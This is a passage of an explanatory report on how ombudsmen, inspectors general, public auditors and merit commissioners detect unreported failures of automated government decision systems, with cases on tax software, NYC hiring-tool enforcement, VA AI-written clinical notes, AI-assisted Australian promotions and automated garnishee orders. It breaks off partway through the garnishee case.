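# Ombudsmen, Inspectors General and Merit Commissioners as Detectors of Unreported AI Failures

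## Ombudsmen, inspectors general and merit commissioners: who they are and how they learn of failures

Ombudsmen, inspectors general, public auditors and merit commissioners are permanent public offices that check the decisions of other government bodies. They are independent of those bodies and have legal powers to examine how the decisions are made. Here, "standing review body" means any of the four. Some of the decisions they review now come from automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or largely determines decisions about people, whether by fixed rules or by machine learning. Such systems can fail without anyone complaining. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the US tax service, found one example in a program that looks for unreported income (TIGTA, 2015). A programming error had left about $2.66 million in penalties uncharged. Taxpayers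 who escaped a penalty had no reason to complain, and presumably none did.

The same audit found that examiners had mistakenly waived penalties, at a cost of about $3.25 million. The programming error, by contrast, was a system fault, which is an error in a system's design, rules or legal basis that affects many decisions rather than just one. A failure is unreported if no complaint, incident report or disclosure about it exists when someone finds it. Whether standing review bodies find many unreported failures depends first on what prompts them to look.

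### What each office can do

An ombudsman investigates maladministration, roughly the unlawful, unfair or incompetent running of public services. More than 140 states have such an office at some level of government, according to the Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), a set of standards from the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Under these standards, anyone may complain to the ombudsman free of charge, and the ombudsman may also open a case without a complaint. The office should have an enforceable right to see all relevant documents, databases and other materials, including confidential ones, and to demand written explanations from officials. Access to databases is useful where software is involved, because a letter or case file may show a decision without the rule that produced it.

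After an investigation, an ombudsman can usually recommend a remedy but not order one. The Venice Commission's standards add a right to demand a reply within a set time and to tell parliament when officials do not comply. National laws vary, but Australia's federal office works in much this way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) reports on an investigation that began with one man's complaint about an automated decision. It describes the Ombudsman's power to make recommendations about unlawful, unreasonable or unjust conduct and to ask how the agency intends to act on them. The New South Wales Ombudsman also accepts complaints about the software itself, where an agency may have designed an automated decision system improperly.

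An inspector general works inside a government department, audits and investigates it, and reports to its head and to the legislature. More than seventy US federal bodies have one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). Inspectors general mostly choose their own projects. A department head, a member of Congress or an employee may ask for a review, but the inspector general can decline unless a law requires the review. The office has direct access to the department's records and can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for information. In eight agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Justice, the head can block an inquiry on limited grounds such as national security.

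Inspectors general have no power to correct the problems they find, partly because an office that helped to run a programme could hardly audit it impartially. They can report those problems to Congress through the department head, who must forward their half-yearly reports within 30 days and may add comments but not alter the text. For "particularly serious or flagrant problems", the limit is seven days.

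Public auditors examine how government bodies spend money and run programmes, usually on behalf of the legislature. The US federal auditor is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which Congress created in 1921. It can start a review on its own initiative or at the request of a committee or either house of Congress, and it can sue an agency that withholds records. Like an inspector general, it makes recommendations, and agencies must then tell the relevant congressional committees what they have done or plan to do about them.

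A merit commissioner checks whether public-service appointments and promotions went to the best-qualified candidates. The Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *Merit Commissioner* describes how the Canadian province's commissioner monitors appointments and conducts the final review when an unsuccessful employee disputes a staffing decision. Australia's federal counterpart, the Merit Protection Commissioner, has about 15 staff. Selection panels consist largely of people, so these offices' record applies to automated systems mostly by analogy.

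The Australian office is a partial exception to the rule that review bodies only recommend. The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) describes how staff handling a disputed promotion collect the candidates' statements, referees' reports, the selection report and any interview notes, and pass them to a review committee. If the committee decides that another applicant has more merit, it must make a new promotion decision. The Commissioner can only recommend changes to misconduct findings and other workplace decisions, though agencies accepted all of these recommendations in 2024–25.

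According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Merit in the APS*, reviews that year overturned 11 of 355 promotion decisions (3%) and led agencies to set aside or vary 24 of 61 misconduct decisions (39%). These figures cover only decisions that somebody disputed, so they are not error rates for the public service. For jobs advertised before April 2025, only permanent public servants in the five lowest grades could ask for a review of a promotion, and only if they had applied for the job and the winner was also a permanent public servant. An outside candidate whom the panel had wrongly passed over could not ask for one.

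### Fire alarms and police patrols

Legislatures face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since agencies make far more decisions than any committee could read. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for the US Congress to handle it. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations of its goals, and the knowledge that someone may look discourages further violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, accuse an agency of violating Congress's goals and seek a remedy, and then waits for them to do so.

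The Congressional Research Service describes the annual hearings on agency budgets as a patrol. Its example of a fire alarm is the 2014 scandal over veterans' hospitals. CNN, other media and the veterans department's own inspector general reported long waits for care and the deaths of veterans who were still waiting. Congress then investigated and passed legislation.

McCubbins and Schwartz thought it reasonable for legislators to prefer alarms, largely because patrolling takes more resources. Patrolling means reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings, according to a lecture summary from MIT OpenCourseWare. Much of that work will go into decisions that turn out to be fine. With an alarm system, people who have a stake in the decisions do the watching. They can cover more activity, in more depth, than Congress could by itself, and legislators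 can keep their time for problems that others have already found and partly analysed. So a Congress that appears to neglect oversight may just be using a method that takes fewer resources.

The argument depends on people sounding the alarm. McCubbins and Schwartz wrote, in a passage the Congressional Research Service quotes, that the public and organised interests "can be counted on to sound an alarm" most of the time when an agency has arguably violated Congress's goals. Hall and Miler (2008) dropped the qualification when they summarised the article, writing that disaffected interests "invariably" sound the alarm. Both versions assume that people notice when an agency has harmed them, or that an organised group notices for them, and that they then speak up.

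Seifter (2018) questioned this for the American states. State agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, fewer watchdog groups follow them closely, and the state-level press that might cover them is shrinking. The uncharged tax penalties are a harder problem for the theory than this shortage of watchers. More watchers would have made little difference, because the people best placed to see the error gained from it.

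Patrols also have limits. They cover only a sample, and the patroller has to recognise an error on seeing it. To decide where to look, patrollers can use GAO's High-Risk List, which names the government operations most exposed to waste, fraud, abuse and mismanagement. GAO has kept the list since 1990 and normally updates it every two years.

### Investigations without a complaint

For an ombudsman or a merit commissioner, the nearest thing to a patrol is an own-initiative investigation (called "own motion" in Australia), which the office can open without a complaint. The Merit Protection Commissioner gained this power in April 2025 and can now audit a whole recruitment exercise even when no candidate has objected. The Commissioner's *Find out if a promotion decision and selection exercise has been reviewed* lists an own-motion review of a recruitment round at the Department of Home Affairs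 among the reviews in progress.

An investigation is called "own-initiative" if the office itself decided to open it, however the office learned of the problem. An ombudsman can open one after reading a newspaper report or after an agency has admitted a failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) came from an own-initiative investigation that followed a briefing by the department whose system had been unlawfully cancelling people's benefits. A count of own-initiative investigations therefore overstates how often an office finds problems without being prompted.

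### Who noticed first

Accounts of a failure often treat four events as one: the failure occurs, someone recognises it as a system fault, someone investigates it, and someone remedies it. Years can pass between these events, and their order can change. The unlawful benefit cancellations began in April 2022. Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising the department on a separate issue. The department took the first step towards a remedy in July 2024, when it paused the cancellations, months before the Ombudsman's investigation. It told the Ombudsman late that year, and the Ombudsman reported in August 2025.

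By the Commonwealth Ombudsman's own account, the outside lawyers were the first detector, the person or body that first recognised the failure as a fault of the system. Someone who saw only the press release, *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025), could easily think the office had discovered it. "Uncovers" is fair if it means establishing in public what went wrong and why.

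The same question applies to the veterans' hospitals. The inspector general's 2014 report had "Review of Alleged Patient Deaths" in its title, so someone had made the allegation before the review. The inspector general helped alert Congress, but was also responding to an alert from someone else. In the tax case, the inspector general appears to have been the first to detect the failure.

What led someone to detect a failure matters as much as who detected it. The lawyers came across the benefit cancellations while working on something else. Governments can't plan for such discoveries, but they can plan and repeat audits. Employee tips fall in between, because an office can protect and encourage informants but can't decide when one will come forward.

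Someone who complains about a decision often knows only their own case. If an ombudsman's staff work out from a single complaint that the software mishandles everyone in the same position, the ombudsman is the first detector of the system fault, but the failure was not unreported, because a complaint already existed. Staff inside an agency may also have understood a fault for years and told nobody outside. The first detector was then an insider, although the public record may name someone else. Each case therefore requires establishing who first detected the fault and what prompted them to look.

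## Why a wrong automated decision may produce no complaint

The person best placed to detect a wrong decision is often the one who receives it. They know the facts of their own case and, if the decision went against them, have a reason to object. Ombudsmen and fire-alarm oversight both depend on such people. But for a wrong decision to produce a complaint that an office can use, the person has to notice a loss, suspect an error, know that a machine was involved, find out where to complain, and file a complaint. The complaint then has to reach an office that can deal with it, and someone has to connect it with other people's complaints.

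In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981), the sociologists of law Felstiner, Abel and Sarat described how an "unperceived injurious experience", a harm that the harmed person doesn't know about, can become a dispute in three steps. "Naming" means perceiving the harm. "Blaming" turns the perceived harm into a grievance, which *Social Psychology and the Emergence of Disputes* summarizes as the belief that someone else is responsible and ought to put it right. "Claiming" means asking for the remedy. The process can stop at any step, and Felstiner and colleagues thought all the steps "subjective, unstable, reactive, complicated, and incomplete". Hammerslev, in *Naming, blaming, claiming*, interviewed the three men forty years later and judged their framework still highly relevant.

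### From a loss to a complaint

People cannot name an injury when there is no loss to perceive, as with the uncharged tax penalties. For some people, the loss is something they never received, such as a job interview. A patient whose medical record omits an allergy has a problem, but would have to read the record to discover it.

People who know about a loss may still see nothing wrong with it. Suppose a hiring program passes 10% of men and 7% of equally qualified women on to an interview. Out of 1,000 women, it rejects 930. At the men's rate it would have rejected 900, but no woman can tell from her letter whether she is one of the extra 30. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* that people may not know whether a system treated them wrongly until someone compares their experience with other people's.

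Surveys can find people who had a grievance and never complained, but not people who never noticed they were harmed. In *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) wrote of a large survey of grievances that many unperceived injuries "simply have no hope of being recorded".

Someone can complain that a benefit payment is too low without knowing that software calculated it, and a thorough investigator may find the software. But nothing in such a complaint points to software, so it looks like any other disputed payment. Other complaints depend on knowing about the software, since nobody can report an employer for failing to check its hiring program without first learning that the employer uses one.

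Filing a complaint takes time and some confidence, and a job applicant who hopes to apply to the same employer again has a reason not to complain. People often don't challenge even a formal refusal they have a right to appeal, as in Medicare Advantage, the private plans within US public health insurance for older people.

### A worked example

Suppose an automated system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong, so 1,000 people receive a wrong decision. Each share in the table is the proportion of people at one step who go on to the next. The shares are invented, except the last, which matches a small test in New York described below.

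| Step | Share who go on | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Receives a wrong decision | – | 1,000 |
| Notices a loss | 0.5 | 500 |
| Suspects an error | 0.4 | 200 |
| Knows that a machine was involved | 0.5 | 100 |
| Finds a channel and files | 0.2 | 20 |
| Reaches the right office | 0.25 | 5 |

The result is five complaints, or one for every 200 wronged people. No step loses more than four in five of the people who reach it, but the losses compound. An official who treated the number of complaints as the number of errors would estimate the error rate at 0.005% instead of 1%.

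Repairing the complaints system would recover only some of the missing complaints. The right office would receive 20 if every complaint reached it, and 100 if everyone who knew that a machine had wronged them also filed. The other 900 people did not know, so a better phone line or web form would not lead them to complain. Some of them might have found out if the decision letter had explained that software made the decision and what information it used.

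People also often complain about correct decisions. If one in a thousand of the 99,000 people whom the system treated properly did so, they would add 99 complaints to the five about real errors, and fewer than one complaint in twenty would concern a real error.

Now suppose that ten regional offices use the same software and handle their own complaints, and that each of the five complaints is equally likely to go to any of them. There is a 30% chance that all five go to different offices, and only about a 9% chance that any office receives three or more. An office with one complaint may handle it well, by correcting the decision, apologising and paying what it owes, but the software will go on making the same mistake. To see a pattern, someone has to collect the complaints in one place and record which system each one concerns.

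Estimating the number of errors from the number of complaints is just as hard. Five complaints imply about 1,000 wrong decisions if one wronged person in 200 gets a complaint through, but only about ten if one in two does. An office that sees only the complaints can't tell which is the case. Receiving no complaints is little more informative. At the one-in-200 rate, if people complain independently of each other, 100 wronged people would produce no complaints 61% of the time, and even 600 would produce none about 5% of the time.

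### Who reports

The example gives everybody the same chance of complaining, but some groups report harm more readily than others, which makes it hard to learn from complaints which groups a system harms most. Dai and colleagues worked out what can still be learned from a database of individual reports about one system. Their method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. If a group makes up 10% of loan applicants and 17.5% of the people reporting unfair refusals, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

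If one group reports a lender at 1.75 times the average rate, the lender may be treating that group worse, or the group may just be quicker to report. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define a "report-to-incidence ratio", which is the rate of reports divided by the rate of actual harms. If the group's ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, quicker reporting can explain only part of the difference, and the group must suffer harm at no less than 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average rate. Dai and colleagues tested the method on mortgage decisions and on reports of vaccine side effects. It identified groups already known to fare worse, using a fraction of the data that had first revealed the problem.

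By the same arithmetic, the method can miss a group that is harmed more often than average. If a group suffers harm at twice the average rate but has half the average report-to-incidence ratio, it will supply exactly its population share of the reports and won't stand out. The database's managers can't work out each group's ratio from the reports alone. They need outside evidence, such as checks of decisions that nobody disputed. A fault could also fall mainly on people who are less able to complain, such as those who can't read the letter, and five complaints from 1,000 wronged people would then be an optimistic estimate.

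### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, should make some of these steps easier for people looking for work. It covers "automated employment decision tools", which are programs built on machine learning or statistics that replace or substantially assist human judgement in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out an employer's three main duties. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, comparing how often it selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city that it will use such a tool on them. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 per day.

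New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and, on its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required bias audit. In principle, a candidate learns about the tool from the employer's notice, can look up the audit and can complain to the department.

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested the beginning of that chain a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a diligent job seeker might. They had an hour's training and up to half an hour for each employer. Eighteen employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit, often finding nothing. When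 the researchers wrote to employers, the 26 replies revealed two more audits that the students had missed.

These low numbers don't prove that employers were breaking the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. Coverage depends on how the employer uses a tool, for example whether it gives the tool's score more weight than any other criterion, so the law can cover one company and not another that uses identical software. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. *Null Compliance* is named for this uncertainty, since a missing notice shows neither compliance nor a breach. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

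A real applicant who sees no notice also can't tell whether the employer uses no software, uses software the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, since a published audit that shows a large gap between groups could help someone suing for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, a common rule of thumb for possible discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

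Complaints were rare from the start, and *Null Compliance* reports none that were known. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told a city council committee that the department had not received a significant number. She also said that it was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). According to Hoodline (2026), the department had received two complaints in two years.

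That count comes from the New York State Comptroller, the state's public auditor, whose December 2025 audit covered the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read policies and made test calls to 311, the city's general line for information and complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place instead of the department.

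The percentage rests on only 12 test calls, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide. Three reached the department, eight went to the state labor department, and one went back to the employer. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that on this last call the operator told the caller to submit the complaint to the company supposedly breaking the law, and that operators did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, so their firm gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

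If the twelve calls were a random sample of all such calls, the true share reaching the department could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The calls also tested only one step, and they may have been easier to route than a real applicant's because the auditors already knew the law and had a violation to describe.

Even if the city also lost three in four real complaints, the two that arrived would represent only about eight attempts in two years, in a city of more than eight million people. Poor routing therefore probably explains only a small part of why complaints were so rare. More of the explanation must be that people never called, either because they didn't know about the tool or the law or because they had nothing to complain about. The Comptroller recommended that the department investigate the reasons, but Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined.

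The department had also reviewed published bias audits from 32 companies without waiting for complaints, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential breaches, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law. If the Comptroller is right, the department missed nearly all the problems even when it looked for them itself.

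The 17 are potential breaches of rules about testing and disclosure, and nobody has counted the applicants whom these tools rejected unfairly. That count might bear little relation to the number of breaches, because the law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be. An employer can follow every rule while using a biased tool, and can also break the posting rule when its tool is fair. The 32 companies were also an unusual group, because they came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified employers with published audits. The group would not have included an employer that used a covered tool, skipped the audit and told nobody.

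The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for filing, staff training, better tracking of complaints, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It declined to research the low complaint numbers, to set up a process for finding violations other than through complaints, or to investigate all of the potential breaches, though it might look at some. *Null Compliance* had described the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, but according to Timko and Schmidt's account of the audit, the law allows proactive enforcement and the department rarely used it.

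In the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), two lawyers who advise employers warn companies not to assume that little visible enforcement means low risk, because violations often come to light only in structured reviews.

Enforcement may also be becoming more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create a separate city office with an online portal for complaints about AI. The portal would mainly help people who already have something to report, while analysts might find violations that no applicant could see.

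### AI-written notes in veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) cannot tell afterwards which of its hospitals' patient records AI helped to write. It gives staff two general-purpose AI chat tools that they may use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician enters details of a case, asks the tool to, for example, draft a note about an appointment, and can copy the result into the patient's record.

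The VA's inspector general opened a national review of these tools in October 2025. The inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in the health service and the technology office. They used Copilot Chat, one of the tools under review, to go through the evidence, then checked its output against the originals. They did not report comparing a sample of AI-written notes with what happened in the appointments. The review could therefore establish whether the VA had a way of catching errors, but not how many errors there were.

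VA OIG considered one finding urgent enough to publish in January, before it had finished its review. Its short memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that the health service had no formal mechanism "to identify, track, or resolve risks associated with generative AI". The officials promoting the tools had not coordinated with the VA's National Center for Patient Safety before introducing them for clinical use.

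The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. The VA could not measure how widely clinicians used the tools, so the inspectors looked for indirect signs of use. Two internal discussion sites about AI had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days. Staff had shared 135 prompts (written instructions for the tools) through an internal application. Of these, 79 were clinical: 56 for drafting notes, 17 for summarising care and six for other purposes.

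The VA had classified Ambient AI Scribe, a product it was piloting to listen to appointments and draft notes, as "high-impact". Under federal policy, that label requires testing before use, continuing monitoring and a route for appeals. The VA had not given the label to its chat tools, although they did much the same job. Its AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine, but VA OIG rejected the comparison because the tools compose new text instead of finding existing pages. Because the chat tools lacked the label, the VA did not apply the safeguards that might have helped it spot a pattern of errors.

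Clinicians and safety staff had their own channel, the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which records medical errors and near misses but had no category for AI. In 2025 the patient safety center asked the Defense Department's health agency, which shares the system, to add AI to the list of causes, but no formal decision followed. A safety manager dealing with a note that an AI tool had drafted badly might record what happened to the patient, such as a wrong dose, and not mention the tool. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found no mention of AI when they searched it.

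The notes may have contained errors even though the search found nothing. The inspector general cites a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues in which AI-written clinical notes had a hallucination rate of 1.5%. Hallucinations are invented statements that the software presents as fact. The study classed 44% of them as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The software also left out 3.5% of the sentences containing relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major.

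The study did not measure the VA's tools, and VA clinicians may correct many errors before saving a note. But *VA watchdog issues warning on AI use by medical staff* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that VA GPT alone had nearly 100,000 users in September 2025, so some mistakes worth reporting seem likely. Hospital reporting systems miss many harmful events even of familiar kinds, so a plausible explanation for the empty search is that they failed to record an unfamiliar kind.

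The inspector general found that the VA lacked the means to notice a patient harmed by an AI-written note, and did not identify any such patient. A VA spokesperson told Nieberg that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that the appropriate staff always make decisions about care. This practice may well prevent injuries, but without labels or a reporting category the VA has little data to check whether it does.

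After the January memorandum, the VA gave the patient safety center a seat on the committee that assesses AI, and by May it had added the center's safety information to support materials for upcoming tools. It was also working with the Defense Department's health agency to include an AI category in the next update of the reporting system, and planned to teach staff to recognise and report AI-related events.

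The inspector general recommended that the health service define which clinical uses are allowed and who oversees them, consider extending to the chat tools the safeguards it applies to Ambient AI Scribe, and build AI into its existing safety programmes. The health service agreed with the first recommendation in principle and with the other two outright, and set a target date of April 2027 for all three. Its plan includes unspecified "transparency mechanisms", which might mean labels on notes.

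Nieberg also asked Vietnam Veterans of America whether its members had reported problems. James McCormick, its head of government affairs, said it had received no complaints about AI at the VA, though he supported a closer look at the tools if problems had come up. Fire-alarm oversight relies on organised groups like this one to notice what individuals miss, but the group can only pass on what its members tell it. To complain, a member would have had to read their record, spot a mistake, guess without a label that AI had made it, and think to tell the group.

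The group's silence is more reassuring the less likely it would have been if members had been harmed. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI-written notes have harmed none of the group's members or 100 of them. If each harmed member had the one-in-200 chance from the worked example of producing a complaint about AI, the group would hear nothing 61% of the time even if 100 were harmed. On learning that there were no complaints, this person should lower their estimate of the chance of harm from 50% to about 38%. If members had no way of connecting a mistake with AI, the estimate should stay at 50%.

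If each harmed member instead had a one-in-ten chance of complaining, the probability of hearing nothing from 100 of them would be about 1 in 38,000, so silence would be strong evidence that the notes had not harmed that many people. Labels on AI-written notes would therefore be useful even if no patient ever complained, because they would make the absence of complaints more informative.

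## From one disputed decision to a fault in the whole system

A handful of complaints can lead an office to a system fault that no complainant mentioned, but only if someone notices what the complaints have in common or asks a question the complainants did not. Two Australian offices found faults this way, one while reviewing public service promotions and the other while investigating the collection of unpaid fines. Without the complaints, neither office would have had much reason to look. But the complainants wanted a job or their grocery money back, and nothing in the published record suggests that any of them had seen the fault behind their own case.

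### Eleven overturned promotions

In December 2020 Services Australia, the federal agency that pays welfare and health benefits, advertised jobs at two grades and received about 18,000 applications. To save staff time on sifting and interviewing, it hired a recruitment firm and tried a new online process, which the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022) describes as using "AI-assisted and automated" techniques. Candidates took a series of assessments, including psychometric tests, questionnaires and recorded video answers to questions. Each assessment had a pass mark, and candidates who missed it were eliminated. The rating on the last assessment decided whether a candidate entered a pool of people suitable for promotion. From August 2021 the agency filled vacancies from these pools, promoting 747 public servants.

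A public servant who missed out on a promotion had 14 days from its official notice to ask for a review. A committee of three independent members then compared that person with the one promoted. It could consider evidence that had not been part of the original process, interview the candidates or ring more referees. The committee decided only which candidate had more merit for the job, and did not examine the selection process or look for faults in it.

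This narrow question made the committees a useful check on the software. They were judging the same people again by a different method, so they did not have to understand how the software had scored anyone. Sixteen committees reviewed 115 promotions from the round and overturned 11.

| 2021–22 | Services Australia round | All other promotions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for review | 279 | 587 | 866 |
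| Promotion decisions reviewed | 115 | 154 | 269 |
| Decisions overturned | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Share of reviewed decisions overturned | 9.6% | 0.6% | 4.5% |

Of the 866 applications, 486 never led to a review, largely because many applicants had applied only as a precaution. Employees who had themselves won promotion made 617 of the 733 applications that the office found eligible. They applied so that they could contest a colleague's promotion from the same round if a committee gave their own job to someone else. If no losing candidate applied, there was nothing to review and these applications lapsed. One application could also challenge several promotions, so the number of decisions reviewed can't be worked out from the number of applications.

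Coade (2022) wrote in *Third-party AI throws spanner in works for fair APS recruitment process* that the office took up 576 promotion decisions that year, but 576 was the number of applications in the previous year. The committees reviewed 269 decisions and overturned 12, which matches the 4.46% overturn rate that the Commissioner published.

In earlier years committees had overturned between one and four promotions, or about 1% of those they reviewed. If the 12 overturned in 2021–22 had been spread at random among the 269 reviewed, about five would have come from the Services Australia round, and the chance of 11 or more would have been about 1 in 2,000. The true chance is higher, because each committee judged several promotions and an unusually demanding committee could have overturned a few by itself. Still, committees overturned promotions from this round about fifteen times as often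 as others, and differences between committees probably don't explain that.

No candidate could have seen this pattern, because a candidate who won a review learned only that a committee had preferred them to a colleague. The Commissioner's office handled every review and knew which recruitment round each promotion came from, so it could count the cases from each round.

The office then met Services Australia several times to discuss how the agency had designed the process, how its assessments related to the work, and how it had measured candidates' overall suitability. The agency reviewed its recruitment and changed its plans for later rounds. Linda Waugh, then the Commissioner, wrote that the review scheme existed to prevent nepotism and cronyism, and that her office had discovered that year that it could also detect unintended problems in new selection processes.

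The evidence that AI caused the problem is weaker. Unlike in an ordinary round, an outside firm ran the process, no panel interviewed anyone, and a single low score could end an application. The Commissioner did not publish which part had failed. Committees also judge merit as of the day they decide, so they could rank a candidate who had gained experience since applying above the winner even if the software had made no mistake.

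Services Australia also stood out in 2024–25. Committees overturned nine of the 155 Services Australia promotions they reviewed (5.8%) and two of the 200 from all other agencies (1%), according to the Merit Protection Commissioner. The Commissioner gave no cause for the difference and did not mention AI in connection with it. The agency's promotions may be more open to challenge for reasons unrelated to the 2020 process, or its changes may not have fully worked.

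### Candidates the reviews could not reach

Temporary staff, rejected outsiders and anyone who had applied for a different location from the winner's could not ask for a review. The committees compared only the people who took part in a review, so a rejected outsider could have been better than all of them without the committee knowing.

Even eligible employees could miss the chance to seek a review. Services Australia made its promotions over months, so someone who had failed the first online test might have had to spot an official notice long afterwards and act within 14 days. The law did not require agencies to tell employees about their review rights, and Waugh argued that it should. Across the whole public service, losing candidates made only 116 of the year's eligible applications, and the discovery depended on a fraction of those.

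The other 632 promotions from the round stood without review. If committees had overturned them at the same rate, about 60 would have gone to somebody else. The true number could be much lower, since people may have contested the more doubtful promotions. Nobody found out, because the Commissioner then had no power to review a promotion that no one disputed.

The office also struggled to handle the reviews it did receive. Two people assessed applications and supported the committees, mostly by hand, and a surge in September and October 2021 left them with a backlog. Services Australia offered to help, and paid for two more positions and extra hours for the people who chaired the committees. The agency under review was paying for some of the work that exposed its own mistake, which a less cooperative agency might not have offered to do.

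### Guidance, then a power to look

After the case, Waugh's office released *Guidance material for using AI-assisted and automated technologies in public sector recruitment*, which trainees at the Australian Public Service Commission had researched. Macdonald (2022) reported its release that November in *Merit protection commissioner releases new guidance on AI recruitment*. Of 66 agencies that answered a survey for the project, 15 had used such tools in the previous year. Most agencies that had stopped using them said the tools had not worked as intended. The reviews had apparently not revealed those other problems, since the only cluster of overturned promotions came from Services Australia.

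The guidance, which is not binding, advises agencies not to screen people out on the result of one AI-assisted assessment. Services Australia's pass marks had done something close to this. The guidance also suggests running a new tool alongside the old method. An agency that did so would see where the two disagreed before promoting anyone, and could check every kind of candidate, including those with no right of review.

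Waugh left at the end of 2022. Johnson (2024) reported that the full-time post then stayed vacant until Jamie Lowe took over in September 2024. Lowe left for an acting post at the national anti-corruption commission in July 2026, according to NACC (2026).

While Lowe was Commissioner, amending regulations (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) removed the review committees for jobs advertised from April 2025. The Commissioner now decides whether the whole selection exercise was based on merit, and can do so without an application for review.

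The office has made little use of this power so far. The first two applications under the new rules were ineligible. As of May 2026, the Merit Protection Commissioner listed two finished reviews, at the Department of Home Affairs and the Australian Taxation Office. Both began with an application, and both promotions went ahead. The only own-initiative review listed was the unfinished one at Home Affairs.

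The new kind of review might not have caught the Services Australia problem. The old committees found it by assessing the candidates again, without looking at the process. The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Review of selection exercises and promotion decisions* explains that reviews now assess whether the exercise met the legal requirements of merit. A reviewer who mainly checked the paperwork could approve a well-documented test that picked the wrong people. To find such a fault, the reviewer would have to reassess some candidates or demand evidence that the test measured ability to do the job.

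British Columbia's merit commissioner audits randomly chosen appointments, whether or not anyone objected to them, so the office can review an appointment even if every losing candidate was an outsider or suspected nothing. The federal Public Service Commission of Canada also examines appointments in bulk, including jobs filled without advertising, where there may be no losing candidate to complain. Its *Results of the review on the use of non-advertised appointment processes* (2026) covers 448 appointment processes from 33 departments and agencies, which the commission had already examined in earlier audits.

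Random audits can miss a problem concentrated in one recruitment round. Suppose auditors drew 300 appointments at random from a public service that made 15,000 in a year. They would expect about 15 to come from a round of 747 appointments, and at Services Australia's overturn rate only one or two of those would be wrong, too few for the auditors to single out that round. The complaints in 2021 were concentrated where the problem was, which is partly why such a small office could detect it. An office able to use both methods could choose a recruitment round based on complaints and then audit a sample of its appointments.

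### Money taken from bank accounts

The second case involves garnishee orders, which require someone who holds a debtor's money to pay it to the creditor instead. Revenue NSW, the state tax and debt agency of New South Wales, sends them to banks to collect unpaid fines. Only courts used to be able to make these orders, but the agency has had the power to make its own since 1998. It does not warn the debtor that an order is coming. In *Statement from Revenue CEO Scott Johnston*, Johnston pointed out that the debtor will have had at least three notices over 90 days by then.

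Staff at first issued the orders by hand, 6,905 of them in 2010–11. Around 2013 the agency began sending them to banks electronically. From January 2016 software also chose the debtors and issued the orders, with nobody approving them. Every night it sent the major banks a file with thousands of names. By 2018–19 the agency was issuing more than 1.6 million orders a year. The number of people affected was smaller, because one debt could take several orders to collect and an order had no effect if the debtor had no account at that bank.

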